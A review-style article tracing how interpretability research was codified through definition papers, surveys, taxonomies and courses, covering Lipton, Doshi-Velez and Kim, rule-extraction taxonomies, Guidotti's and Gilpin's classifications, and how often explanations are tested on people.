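# Textbooks, survey articles and university courses that codified interpretability

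## What it means to codify a research field

Interpretability is the study of how to make a machine-learning model's behaviour or inner workings understandable to people. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model does well on examples. This makes the model hard to understand, because nobody chooses the weights by hand or can read off from them why the model gave a particular answer. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

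Research on the problem came in two waves. Explainable AI (XAI), prominent from about 2015, mostly explains a model's predictions to users, developers or regulators. Mechanistic interpretability, prominent from about 2020, is the attempt to work out a neural network's internal computations. In little more than a decade, researchers in the two waves have produced surveys, an online textbook, lists of open problems and university courses. The history of these texts bears on an old question about science, which is whether textbooks record what researchers already agree on or help to bring that agreement about.

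### The two waves and their methods

A bank might use a language model to sort customers' letters into urgent and routine. A researcher in explainable AI would ask which words in a particular letter led the model to mark it urgent. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would ask which parts of the network detect a threat of legal action, and through what steps that leads to the label "urgent". Knowing which words mattered helps a clerk check one decision. A correct account of the steps should also make it possible to predict how the model will label future letters.

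Feature attribution is the typical method of explainable AI. It scores each input by its contribution to a prediction. In the bank's letter, "solicitor" might score high and "regards" close to zero. The best-known versions are LIME, which fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. Both are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them after the model is trained. The alternative is an interpretable-by-design model, such as a short decision tree, whose rules the clerk could follow from the letter to the label.

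Researchers use other methods to look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations (the numbers that the layer produces for a given input) to test whether they carry information about a property, such as the letter-writer's anger. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 researchers probed language models for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, among many other properties. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

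Activation patching is meant to supply that missing part. The researcher runs the network on an urgent letter and on a routine one, copies the activation of a single component from the urgent run into the routine run, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the component plays a causal part in the decision. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and researchers often look for one by patching many components in turn. Single neurons are awkward units for this work because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few units from a large stock, with a penalty on using many at once. They hope that each unit will correspond to something a person can name.

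The border between the waves is less clear than their dates suggest. Probing doesn't fit neatly into either, and the roots go further back. In Barez and colleagues' history, Geoffrey Hinton was already studying in 1986 how networks spread a concept over many units. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman traced the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what an image classifier had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Sparse autoencoders descend from work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Language and vision researchers pursued related questions separately for years before many of them came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

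### Codification in the sociology of science

The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton gave "codification" its technical sense in a 1972 essay on age in science, also a chapter of Merton's *The Sociology of Science*. They defined it as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations" (quoted in Oromaner, 1981, *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession*). They argued that in a highly codified field such as physics, a young researcher can learn a compact body of theory and soon contribute something significant. In a less codified field such as sociology, a newcomer has to master a mass of facts and low-level theories, so experience counts for more.

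The sociologist Stephen Cole tested the hypothesis about age in 1979 and found little support for it. Young psychologists were about as likely to make important discoveries as young physicists and chemists, and physicists and sociologists made their first significant contribution at much the same age. Oromaner doubted that citation counts, on which much of this research relied, identify innovative work at all, so Cole's test may not settle the question. The definition is useful even without the hypothesis.

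Interpretability is hardly codified by Zuckerman and Merton's standard. An author can organise a catalogue of methods even if none of them follows from another. In 2026, Barez and colleagues presented the central theoretical ideas of mechanistic interpretability as hypotheses and described the field's scope and standards as still evolving. A looser sense of codification fits better here, which is organising scattered results so that they can be taught, whether or not a theory connects them. Authors and teachers do this work at particular times, so it can be dated.

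In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn tied textbooks to normal science, the long periods in which a research community takes a past achievement as its model and works on the puzzles that remain. Textbooks maintain the consensus by training students in it. When a revolution changes a field's language, problems or standards, its members have to rewrite the textbooks, and they keep only the history that leads to the present view. Before a field has a shared achievement to serve as a model, rival schools each build the subject up from first principles. Kuhn would therefore expect a generally accepted textbook to appear after the field reaches agreement. An earlier book would present one school's view and have competitors.

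Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist, gave textbook authors a more active role. Kuhn acknowledged Fleck's 1935 book on the history of a syphilis test as an inspiration. In *The Philosophical Works of Ludwik Fleck and Their Potential Meaning for Teaching*, Stuckey, Heering and colleagues (2014) describe his distinction between two forms of expert knowledge. Journal science is what specialists write for each other while they are still working on a problem, and it is flexible and full of argument. Handbook science, which Fleck called vademecum science, has been tested and accepted by a wider circle of general experts and changes less easily. Stuckey and colleagues describe textbook knowledge as a further form, through which novices enter the field.

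In Fleck's account, general experts pick the most useful of the specialists' provisional claims, fit them together and teach them to students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* quotes him from 1936: "The textbook changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact." Researchers then build on that fact, and it guides what they notice in later experiments. So Fleck would expect a textbook to help create agreement, and would not be surprised to find one in a field where researchers still disagreed.

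Zuckerman and Merton made no such claim about timing, but they defined codification as the condensing of knowledge into theory. By that definition, a textbook can pass on only as much order as research has found, so a book about an uncodified field will read as a long series of separate methods and cases.

Dates alone are not enough to decide between Kuhn and Fleck. If a textbook comes out during an open dispute and most researchers use its terms ten years later, they may have learned the terms from the book, as Fleck would say, or the author may have guessed correctly which terms would become standard. Evidence for Fleck would have to show influence, such as later authors citing the book for a definition or teachers copying its order of topics. Teaching and research can also diverge, which fits neither account well. American introductory sociology textbooks, for example, kept dividing theory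 into functionalism, conflict theory and symbolic interactionism long after the mainstream of the profession had stopped working that way.

### Kinds of codifying text

Authors codify a field in several kinds of text, and these take very different amounts of agreement for granted.

| Kind of text | What its author does | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Definition paper | Fixes the meaning of a term, or separates several meanings | That the term matters; often that people use it inconsistently |
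| Taxonomy | Sorts methods into named classes by stated criteria | That the methods are comparable and the criteria capture differences that count |
| Survey | Collects and compares a body of literature | A boundary: which papers belong to the subject |
| Textbook | Explains selected methods in an order suited to learning | That the selection will still be worth learning in some years' time |
| Problem list | States what is unsolved and worth solving | Shared goals, without shared answers |
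| Syllabus | Chooses readings and exercises for one class | Very little beyond one teacher's judgment |

A definition paper can be a sign of disagreement, and a field may well produce one before it has anything else to codify. A single syllabus is weak evidence of a canon, but if ten teachers independently assign the same dozen papers, those papers form a canon, whatever anyone says about the state of the field.

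Real texts combine these kinds. The survey by Barez and colleagues contains a taxonomy, a chapter of open problems and a set of code notebooks for practice. They also propose their own framework for evaluating claims in mechanistic interpretability. This is close to Fleck's description of general experts who report on a field and also suggest how its members should judge results. In their chart of methods, they colour representative citations to distinguish formally published work from research without peer review. Including the latter departs from Fleck's account, which assumed that knowledge passes through journals before it reaches the handbook.

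### Measuring speed and stability

Codification lag is the time from a wave's starting paper to its first survey, book or course, so it depends on which paper is chosen as the start. Suppose the first textbook of mechanistic interpretability had appeared in 2024. Its lag would be four years if the wave began with the "Circuits" articles that Chris Olah and colleagues started publishing in 2020, seven if it began with Olah's 2017 work on feature visualisation (images that strongly activate a given part of a network), and ten if it began with the paper by Zeiler and Fergus. A lag is therefore meaningless unless its starting paper is named, and a comparison of two waves should use the same kind of text for both. If, as Kuhn remarked, textbooks trim the past to fit the present, then the founding paper that everyone names is partly a product of codification.

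The median age of a syllabus's readings gives a rough idea of how much a course relies on older work. A reading's age is the year of the course minus the year the reading was published. If a 2024 course assigns five papers, from 2016, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2023, their ages are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 years, so the median is 2 and the mean is 3.2. Replacing the 2016 paper with one from 1986 raises the mean to 9.2 but leaves the median at 2. The median is preferable because one very old paper cannot distort it. If the teacher reuses the original list in 2026, the median rises to 4.

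The relation between a low median and agreement is less clear. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, compared nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines. One of their measures was Price's index, the share of a paper's references published in the five years before it. They predicted more recent references in fields with more consensus, because researchers who settle disputes quickly can build on recent results. For textbooks, the relation seems to be reversed. Cole found that textbooks in the softer sciences relied on more recent work, while textbook content in the harder sciences was more consistent over time.

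The two patterns are compatible if one separates a field's core from its research frontier, as Cole does in *What's Wrong with Sociology?* Fanelli and Glänzel report his view that physics has a larger and more solid core than the softer sciences, which shows in its consistent textbooks, but that physicists at the frontier agree no more than researchers in other fields. An introductory syllabus draws mainly on the core, so very recent readings suggest that the field doesn't have much of a core yet. In an advanced seminar, very recent readings may only mean that the teacher wanted students to see the frontier.

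A wave of research that is four years old cannot supply readings older than that, and the average age of a literature rises simply because time passes. *How Are Academic Age, Productivity and Collaboration Related to Citing Behavior*, a study of researchers' references, found that from the 1980s on, the average age of cited work rose in most of the fields examined, partly because of this mechanical effect. A course's median reading age is therefore safer to compare with the age of the wave, or with an earlier year of the same course, than with a course in an older subject.

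Stability is harder to measure than speed. McFarland and co-authors used the text of published articles to estimate how settled eight disciplines were, taking consensus and rapid discovery as the two marks of a mature science. Their method suits established disciplines with many journal articles. Interpretability is about ten years old and part of its literature is outside journals, so this report relies on four coarser tests.

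The first test of codification is whether independent authors mean the same thing by "interpretability", "feature" or "circuit", and still do some years later. Zachary Lipton's 2016 complaint that researchers used "interpretability" for several different properties is evidence against codification.

Researchers in a field can agree on terminology without agreeing on how to evaluate methods. Suppose two attribution methods pick out different words in the bank's letter. Researchers who favour different methods should be able to name a check whose result they would all accept. If they can't, each can keep claiming success by their own standard.

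A method must survive criticism to qualify, however popular it is. Attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each earlier word, once looked like a ready-made explanation of the model's output. Starting in 2019, researchers debated in published papers whether these weights explain anything. A method survives such a dispute if people keep using it for the purposes that the criticism did not undermine and stop using it for the rest.

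A field's goals can change while its methods stay the same. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations in mechanistic interpretability, including an ambitious one that aims to understand a network completely and a pragmatic one that aims at useful safety interventions and measures progress with proxy tasks. If most researchers came to want only better tools for monitoring models, a teacher who had presented circuit analysis as a step towards complete understanding would need a different reason to teach it, even if every exercise in the course still worked.

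## Two papers that defined interpretability before there was agreement

By 2017, researchers had published thousands of papers on interpretability without agreeing on what the word meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Lipton (2016) wrote that the term had "no formal technical meaning". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found "little consensus" on what interpretability was or how to evaluate it. In a footnote, they reported that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 related publications from the previous five years. Such a search picks up many papers that mention the topic only in passing, but even a tenth of that number would be a large literature. Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't cite Lipton, so they may have reached the same view independently.

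### Lipton's motives and properties

Lipton noticed that authors often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims were quasi-scientific. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

Lipton started with the reasons people give for wanting interpretability. People usually score a predictive model by comparing its predictions with the correct answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. An employer, for example, wants a hiring algorithm to pick productive staff but also to act ethically and legally, and ethics is hard to express as a number for the algorithm to maximise. He found five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

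Trust itself has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy figure is enough and interpretation adds nothing. It may also mean a feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control. In that last sense, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, because relying on a model that fails only where people also fail adds no errors.

Researchers who seek causality hope the model's associations will suggest causes they can test by experiment. Training rewards only association, so the model can at best supply hypotheses.

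Transferability concerns what happens when conditions change, and Lipton's example came from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015. Their model predicted the risk of death for pneumonia patients and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive, and the prediction would become false. A conventional accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same extra care.

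Lipton used "informativeness" to mean helping a person make decisions, as a diagnosis model does when it points a doctor to similar past cases. The demand for fair decisions comes from settings such as courts, where judges use predictions of reoffending and a model's accuracy can't rule out racial discrimination. To contest such a prediction, a defendant needs reasons that someone could show to be false. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A list of similar cases could help a doctor make a diagnosis without revealing the asthma problem.

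Lipton then turned to the properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable. He divided them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He considered transparency at three levels:

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
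- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. They had no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton used these distinctions to dispute the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A doctor could do this on paper for five inputs, but not for 50,000. A decision tree that asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions can have 2<sup>20</sup> endpoints, which is more than a million. The doctor could follow one patient through the twenty questions without understanding the whole tree, so Lipton suggested that simulatability might need two versions, one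 based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has only eleven parameters, so by the test of simulatability it is more transparent than the large linear model or the deep tree.

Decomposability can fail in linear models too. The weight that connects vaccination with flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Linear models also often need heavily transformed inputs to match a deep network, and those inputs may mean little to a reader. Linear models keep their advantage in algorithmic transparency. Lipton also granted that they had the better record in studying the natural world, though he knew of no theoretical reason why.

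Post hoc explanations include generated text, visualisations, similar examples and accounts of what matters near one input. They don't reduce predictive performance, and they are the only kind of interpretability that people offer for their own decisions, since nobody can describe the workings of their own brain. They can also mislead. A text generator trained to imitate human players' explanations of their moves in a game may produce plausible reasons that have little to do with how the game-playing model chose its move. Lipton compared this with admissions officers who cite "leadership" when the real reason is race. He asked authors to say which meaning of interpretability they had in mind and, for post hoc methods, to state an objective and show that the method meets it.

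### Doshi-Velez and Kim's programme of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim started from the Merriam-Webster entry for "interpret" and defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or to present it, "in understandable terms to a human". They conceded that a formal definition of explanation was still elusive and hoped that experiments would gradually lead to a working one.

They also asked when anyone needs an explanation. They thought people could do without one if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and the system so well tested that people trust it anyway. Their examples were advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They argued that the need for an explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that something important is missing from the formal statement of the problem. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty,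 which engineers can measure and reason about. In the pneumonia case, the margin of error around a patient's predicted risk expresses uncertainty, but it would not reveal that the model leaves out the extra treatment for asthma, which is an example of incompleteness.

The argument is close to Lipton's point about the gap between a model's score and what its users want. It gives a reason to look for what is missing but doesn't show that an explanation will reveal it. Researchers have to test the explanation to find out whether it does, and Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of testing.

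Suppose a hospital has a small decision tree that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of death, and wants to know whether showing it to doctors is worthwhile. In an **application-grounded** evaluation, doctors would assess patients with and without the tree, either in their normal work or in a shortened version of it. Researchers would measure whether the doctors made better decisions or noticed the error about asthma. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered explanations written by people an important baseline. This kind of evaluation is the most direct and the most expensive.

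A **human-grounded** evaluation replaces the doctors with lay volunteers and the real task with a simpler one. The researchers might show a volunteer the tree and an invented patient and ask what risk the model will predict, a task Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation. They might instead ask what would have to change about the patient for the model to predict a lower risk, or which of two explanations is better. Good scores would show that people can follow the tree, but not that doctors would treat patients better with it. A volunteer could answer every question about the asthma branch correctly without seeing anything wrong with it.

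A **functionally-grounded** evaluation uses a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, instead of experiments with people. Researchers using tree depth would show that their method predicts more accurately at the same depth or equally well with a shallower tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that shallow trees are understandable. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

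Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at each level to inform the others, so they imagined a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would record how well the method had helped with the task. One cell might hold the result for doctors who used a tree of depth less than four to identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical techniques could then look for hidden factors, perhaps the time available or the user's expertise, that predict which methods will suit a new task. Online shops similarly predict a customer's taste from other customers' ratings. Filling the table would be expensive because each cell requires an experiment in a real application, so they called for shared collections of tasks with experts available to take part.

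### From complaint to standard definition

Surveys need a definition in their opening pages, and these two papers offered definitions and lists. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, summarised Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and three levels before proposing their own taxonomy. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, used the same definition to introduce a survey of methods for language models. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, repeated it alongside Lipton's complaint that the term was unclear. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) credits the wording to Gilpin and colleagues rather than to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

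Lipton's categories spread through *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications. It included his motives in a list of nine "goals" and added two types of post hoc explanation to his four. It also nested his three levels of transparency, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's account doesn't require this nesting, since a person could work through the eleven-parameter network by hand even if nobody could prove that its training would reach a unique solution. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) still used the expanded list of post hoc types to sort 371 medical studies in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*.

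Later papers changed the meanings of some of these terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim used "functionally-grounded evaluation" for any test without people, but Madsen and colleagues use it for measuring whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. They also treat "simulatability" as another name for human-grounded evaluation, although Lipton used the word for a property of a model. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a paper on medical images, attributes to an earlier researcher the view that a model is interpretable if it provides trust, causality, transferability and informativeness for fair and ethical decisions. Those are the five items on Lipton's list, but he listed them as things people hoped to get from interpretability, and doubted that they belonged together.

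Later authors had some basis for treating Lipton's critique as a source of definitions. He wrote that he wanted to propose more specific definitions, and he described his paper as a first step towards a taxonomy. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition also had the advantage of excluding almost nobody, since it leaves open what counts as understandable, and to whom. The citations are the kind of evidence that would support Fleck, but they show agreement only on vocabulary. *Position* (2026), which calls on the field to put foundations before new methods, still finds no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. The 34 responses to its survey of researchers named 40 distinct methods. The lack of a shared definition is the more serious finding, because a variety of methods could be healthy in a field with many different tasks.

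### How often researchers test explanations on people

Later reviewers also used Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels as categories for counting evaluations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences and recorded how the inventors of each new explanation method had evaluated it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger database by keyword and read the papers that seemed to involve human testing. Fotopoulos and colleagues counted evaluations in cancer imaging, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* did the same for dentistry.

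| Review | Papers counted | Evaluation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | 22% had a user study; about 5% tested with domain experts |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability keywords | 0.7% had a confirmed human study |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging, 2017–2024 | 28% had expert or user validation; a further 20% used mixed methods |
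| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | 61 on dental imaging | 46% had clinicians or experts review explanations; 26% had a reader study |

The 0.7% figure is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but not "user study", the most common name for such a test, so they could have missed some papers. They calculated that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Their total also includes any paper with explainability keywords, while Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, so 22% is the better estimate of how often inventors test their methods on people.

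Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with only hand-picked examples fell over the period, though it still averaged 33%, and that more authors reported quantitative measurements. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Some of the human tests were weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and many just asked people whether they found an output explainable.

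The medical figures are higher, perhaps because researchers in those fields have easier access to clinicians. But much of this expert review falls short of application-grounded evaluation, because a radiologist who reviews heat maps and finds them sensible hasn't used them to diagnose anyone. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular clinicians, points out that full application-grounded evaluation takes considerable resources.

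Two experiments on fraud detection suggest what simpler tests can miss. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three fraud analysts worked with real data and explanations from LIME, SHAP and a third attribution method. They were slightly more accurate with explanations than with the model's score alone, but most accurate when they saw only the data. Three analysts are too few to support firm conclusions. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), explanations slowed analysts down without improving their decisions. The analysts still reported more confidence with explanations, so the explanations would have looked successful in a study that measured only confidence.

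Nauta and colleagues report one defence of the shortage of user studies, which is that people favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, and so penalise methods that describe the model more faithfully. A survey by Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, shows how this might happen. In 148 completed questionnaires, people chose the best of several heat maps for photographs of animals. Their choices correlated with the body parts they had named as important, such as an elephant's trunk or a zebra's stripes. The winning method may have matched what respondents expected better than it matched what the network used. The objection is weaker for forward simulation, in which volunteers have to predict what the model will do, whether or not its behaviour is sensible.

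In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) compared eleven surveys and found that researchers relied heavily on functionally-grounded measures, which test explanations without people, and often used the same name for different calculations. One popular measure removes the pixels that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence falls. A method can score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, whether or not the model had relied on them. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard form on which a measure's inventors would state its level of grounding, their evidence that it works and the ways to cheat it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted researchers to validate such measures on people before relying on them, and nine years later Gipiškis and Kurasova were still asking for evidence that the measures work.

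## Surveys that classified explanation methods, and surveys of those surveys

Lipton asked what people mean by interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to test it. People choosing a method also needed to know what kinds there were and how they differed. Two decades earlier, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) had classified one family of methods, those that turn a trained network into if-then rules, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. They thought neural networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation.

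### Rule extraction and the taxonomy of 1995

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, set out the five criteria of the 1995 survey:

- **Expressive power** is the form the rules take, such as plain if-then rules or fuzzy ones ("if income is high").
- **Translucency** is how far the method looks inside the network.
- **Portability** is whether the method works on other kinds of network or needs a special design or training procedure.
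- **Quality** covers accuracy (agreement with the correct answers), fidelity (agreement with the network), consistency (whether retraining the network leads to rules that give the same predictions) and comprehensibility, which researchers usually measured by the number and length of the rules.
- **Complexity** is the amount of computation the method needs.

In *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, Al Iqbal (2011) considered translucency the most important of these because it determines how a method works. Andrews and colleagues divided it into three classes. A **decompositional** method finds rules for each unit of the network and then merges them. Suppose a unit in the bank's letter-sorting network receives signals for the words "solicitor", "deadline" and "complaint", with weights of 4, 3 and 3, and becomes active when the total exceeds 5. One word is not enough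 but any two are, so the rule is "active if at least two of the three words occur". The search quickly becomes very large, since a unit with 30 on-off inputs has 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, more than a billion.

A **pedagogical** method ignores the weights and uses only the network's outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents one example, Trepan, which submits cases to a network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. An **eclectic** method combines the two approaches. DEDEC, for instance, analyses the weights to find which inputs matter and then learns rules from examples.

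In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) called the scheme the ADT taxonomy, after the initials of its inventors. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers that introduced rule-extraction methods for feedforward networks, the first from 1988 and many from the 1990s. Although the taxonomy was clear and well known, the number of new papers then fell, possibly because interest in neural networks did, and recovered only when interpretability became popular again.

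Later authors kept more of the scheme's vocabulary than its structure, and most subsequent surveys of rule extraction used only translucency. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) criticised the five criteria for overlapping, since the quality of a set of rules depends heavily on what the rules can express. Translucency and portability also overlap, because a method that needs only a network's outputs will work on any model that produces outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues had trouble separating the two criteria. They matched portability to the modern distinction between post hoc and built-in interpretability in one passage, and to the distinction between methods for any model and those for one type of model in another.

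In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Ras, van Gerven and Haselager kept the three classes of translucency and listed a 2016 method by Marco Ribeiro, the first author of the LIME paper, as pedagogical. They dropped consistency but kept fidelity, which they called arguably the most important property of an explanation. The publisher lists 966 works that cite the 1995 survey.

The old criteria were of little use for classifying explanations of single predictions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues identified 81 distinct methods, of which 78 explain the whole network and three explain one decision. One early classification used "local" for methods that work unit by unit. In explainable AI, the word now describes explanations of a single prediction, such as those LIME produces.

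### The four problems of Guidotti and colleagues

In February 2018, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues wrote in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that results were scattered and that "a systematic organization and classification of these methodologies is missing". They listed the criteria from the 1995 survey, but that survey covered only one kind of explanation for one kind of model. They wanted a scheme that covered every kind of both, and they classified methods by the problem each one solves.

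In their notation, *b* is a black box, meaning a model whose reasoning people can't follow, and *D* is a set of data. They defined four problems:

- **Model explanation.** Find a function *f* that takes *b* and *D* and returns an understandable model *c* that imitates *b* on all inputs: *f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*. People read the explanation off *c*.
- **Outcome explanation.** Explain the prediction for one record *x*. The imitation *c* has to be understandable only for that prediction.
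- **Inspection.** Return a picture or text *v* that shows how *b* works or why it favours some predictions: *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v*. No imitation is necessary.
- **Transparent design.** Learn an understandable model directly from the data, without any black box.

The first two problems depend on imitation, so fidelity matters as well as accuracy. Suppose the bank's network labels 920 of 1,000 letters correctly, and a decision tree built to imitate it matches the network's label on 940, a fidelity of 94%. The tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 86% to 98%, depending on which model is right about each of the 60 letters they label differently.

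Guidotti and colleagues also sorted methods by type of explanation, black box and data. They distinguished eight types of explanation, including rules, feature importance and typical examples. Their main table also has columns for whether a method works on any black box and whether it makes random changes to the data. They noted that the first of these columns renamed the old distinction between pedagogical and decompositional methods.

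In this scheme, LIME solves the outcome explanation problem by returning feature importance, and it works for any black box and any type of data. To explain why the network marked a letter urgent, LIME would generate random variations of the letter, give more weight to those closest to the original and fit a linear model to the network's outputs. Guidotti and colleagues considered it a weakness that LIME must first convert the data into yes-or-no features that people are supposed to understand.

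The table splits saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a prediction, between two categories. It lists Grad-CAM, which produces such maps for images, as an outcome explanation, and Integrated Gradients, which also scores the parts of one input, as a form of inspection. The two methods calculate their scores differently, but a user could use either one to answer the same question, such as why a network identified a wolf in a photograph.

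Decision trees appear under three of the four problems. A tree trained directly on the data falls under transparent design, and a tree that imitates a network, such as Trepan's, falls under model explanation. TreeView, which uses a tree to show how a deep network divides up its inputs, falls under inspection. These placements are reasonable because the tree relates to the model differently in each case, and it makes the decisions itself only in transparent design.

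Al Iqbal had questioned whether trees like Trepan's were worthwhile, since a tree could be trained on the original data without the imperfect network. One advantage of using the network is that it can label as many extra cases as the tree needs, so the lower branches don't have to rely on a handful of examples. Guidotti and colleagues also report a 2009 experiment by Ulf Johansson and colleagues, in which trees trained on the original data alone were the least accurate on new cases. Trees trained on both the data and the network's answers were significantly more accurate.

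Some placements are harder to defend. One method in the table uses cooperative game theory, as SHAP does, to explain individual predictions of any black box. Guidotti and colleagues classified it as transparent design, although their own description of it fits outcome explanation. They described another method as an inspection that explains outcomes, which puts it in two classes.

Of the 54 methods in the table, 22 explain a whole model, 13 inspect one, 12 design a transparent one and only seven explain single outcomes. Guidotti and colleagues observed that outcome explanation was becoming the most studied problem, but the table shows how much of the literature came from the older tradition of imitating whole models.

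For lack of literature, they did not address whether the investigator may query the black box at will or whether all the information it uses is known. Both questions matter to anyone who investigates a company's model from outside. They concluded that researchers still had no agreement on what an explanation is. Some offered rules, others a tree or a typical example, and nobody had seriously tried to measure how understandable these were.

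### The same method in different classes

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues published their survey later in 2018 and compared their taxonomy with Guidotti's. Theirs covers only deep networks and classifies explanations by the part of the network they are about. An explanation of processing shows why an input leads to an output, like a record of the steps a program executed. An explanation of representation describes what information the network holds, like a description of a program's data structures. The third class contains networks built to produce their own explanations.

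| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outcome explanation | Processing |
| Grad-CAM | Outcome explanation | Processing |
| Integrated Gradients | Inspection | Processing |
| Attention map from an image-captioning network | Outcome explanation | Explanation-producing |
| Pictures of what activates single neurons | Inspection | Representation |
| Decision tree that imitates a network | Model explanation | Processing |
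| Decision tree trained directly on data | Transparent design | No class, since it isn't a deep network |

Neither arrangement is better in every respect. Gilpin and colleagues grouped the two saliency methods together, which makes sense to a user, but they also grouped LIME with decision trees that imitate a whole network. Their representation class comes closest to what researchers later called mechanistic interpretability, since it covers the roles of layers, neurons and directions in a network's internal space. That class had fewer methods than the other two, they suspected because such explanations are hard to evaluate.

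They designed the classes with evaluation in mind. An imitation of a network can be scored on how closely it matches the original, but a claim about what a network represents needs a different test. They describe one in which researchers trained several versions of an image classifier on pictures with the class name printed on top, varying how often the name was correct. Some versions learned to rely on the printed word, and the researchers could then check whether their explanation method picked out those versions.

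*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada, covered 381 papers. They classified methods by whether they are built in or post hoc, explain one prediction or the whole model, and work for any model or only one type. Among the techniques that work for any model, they put LIME and other imitation models under visualisation, alongside plots of how predictions vary with an input. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, whose survey spread Lipton's categories, placed LIME under both "explanation by simplification" and "local explanation".

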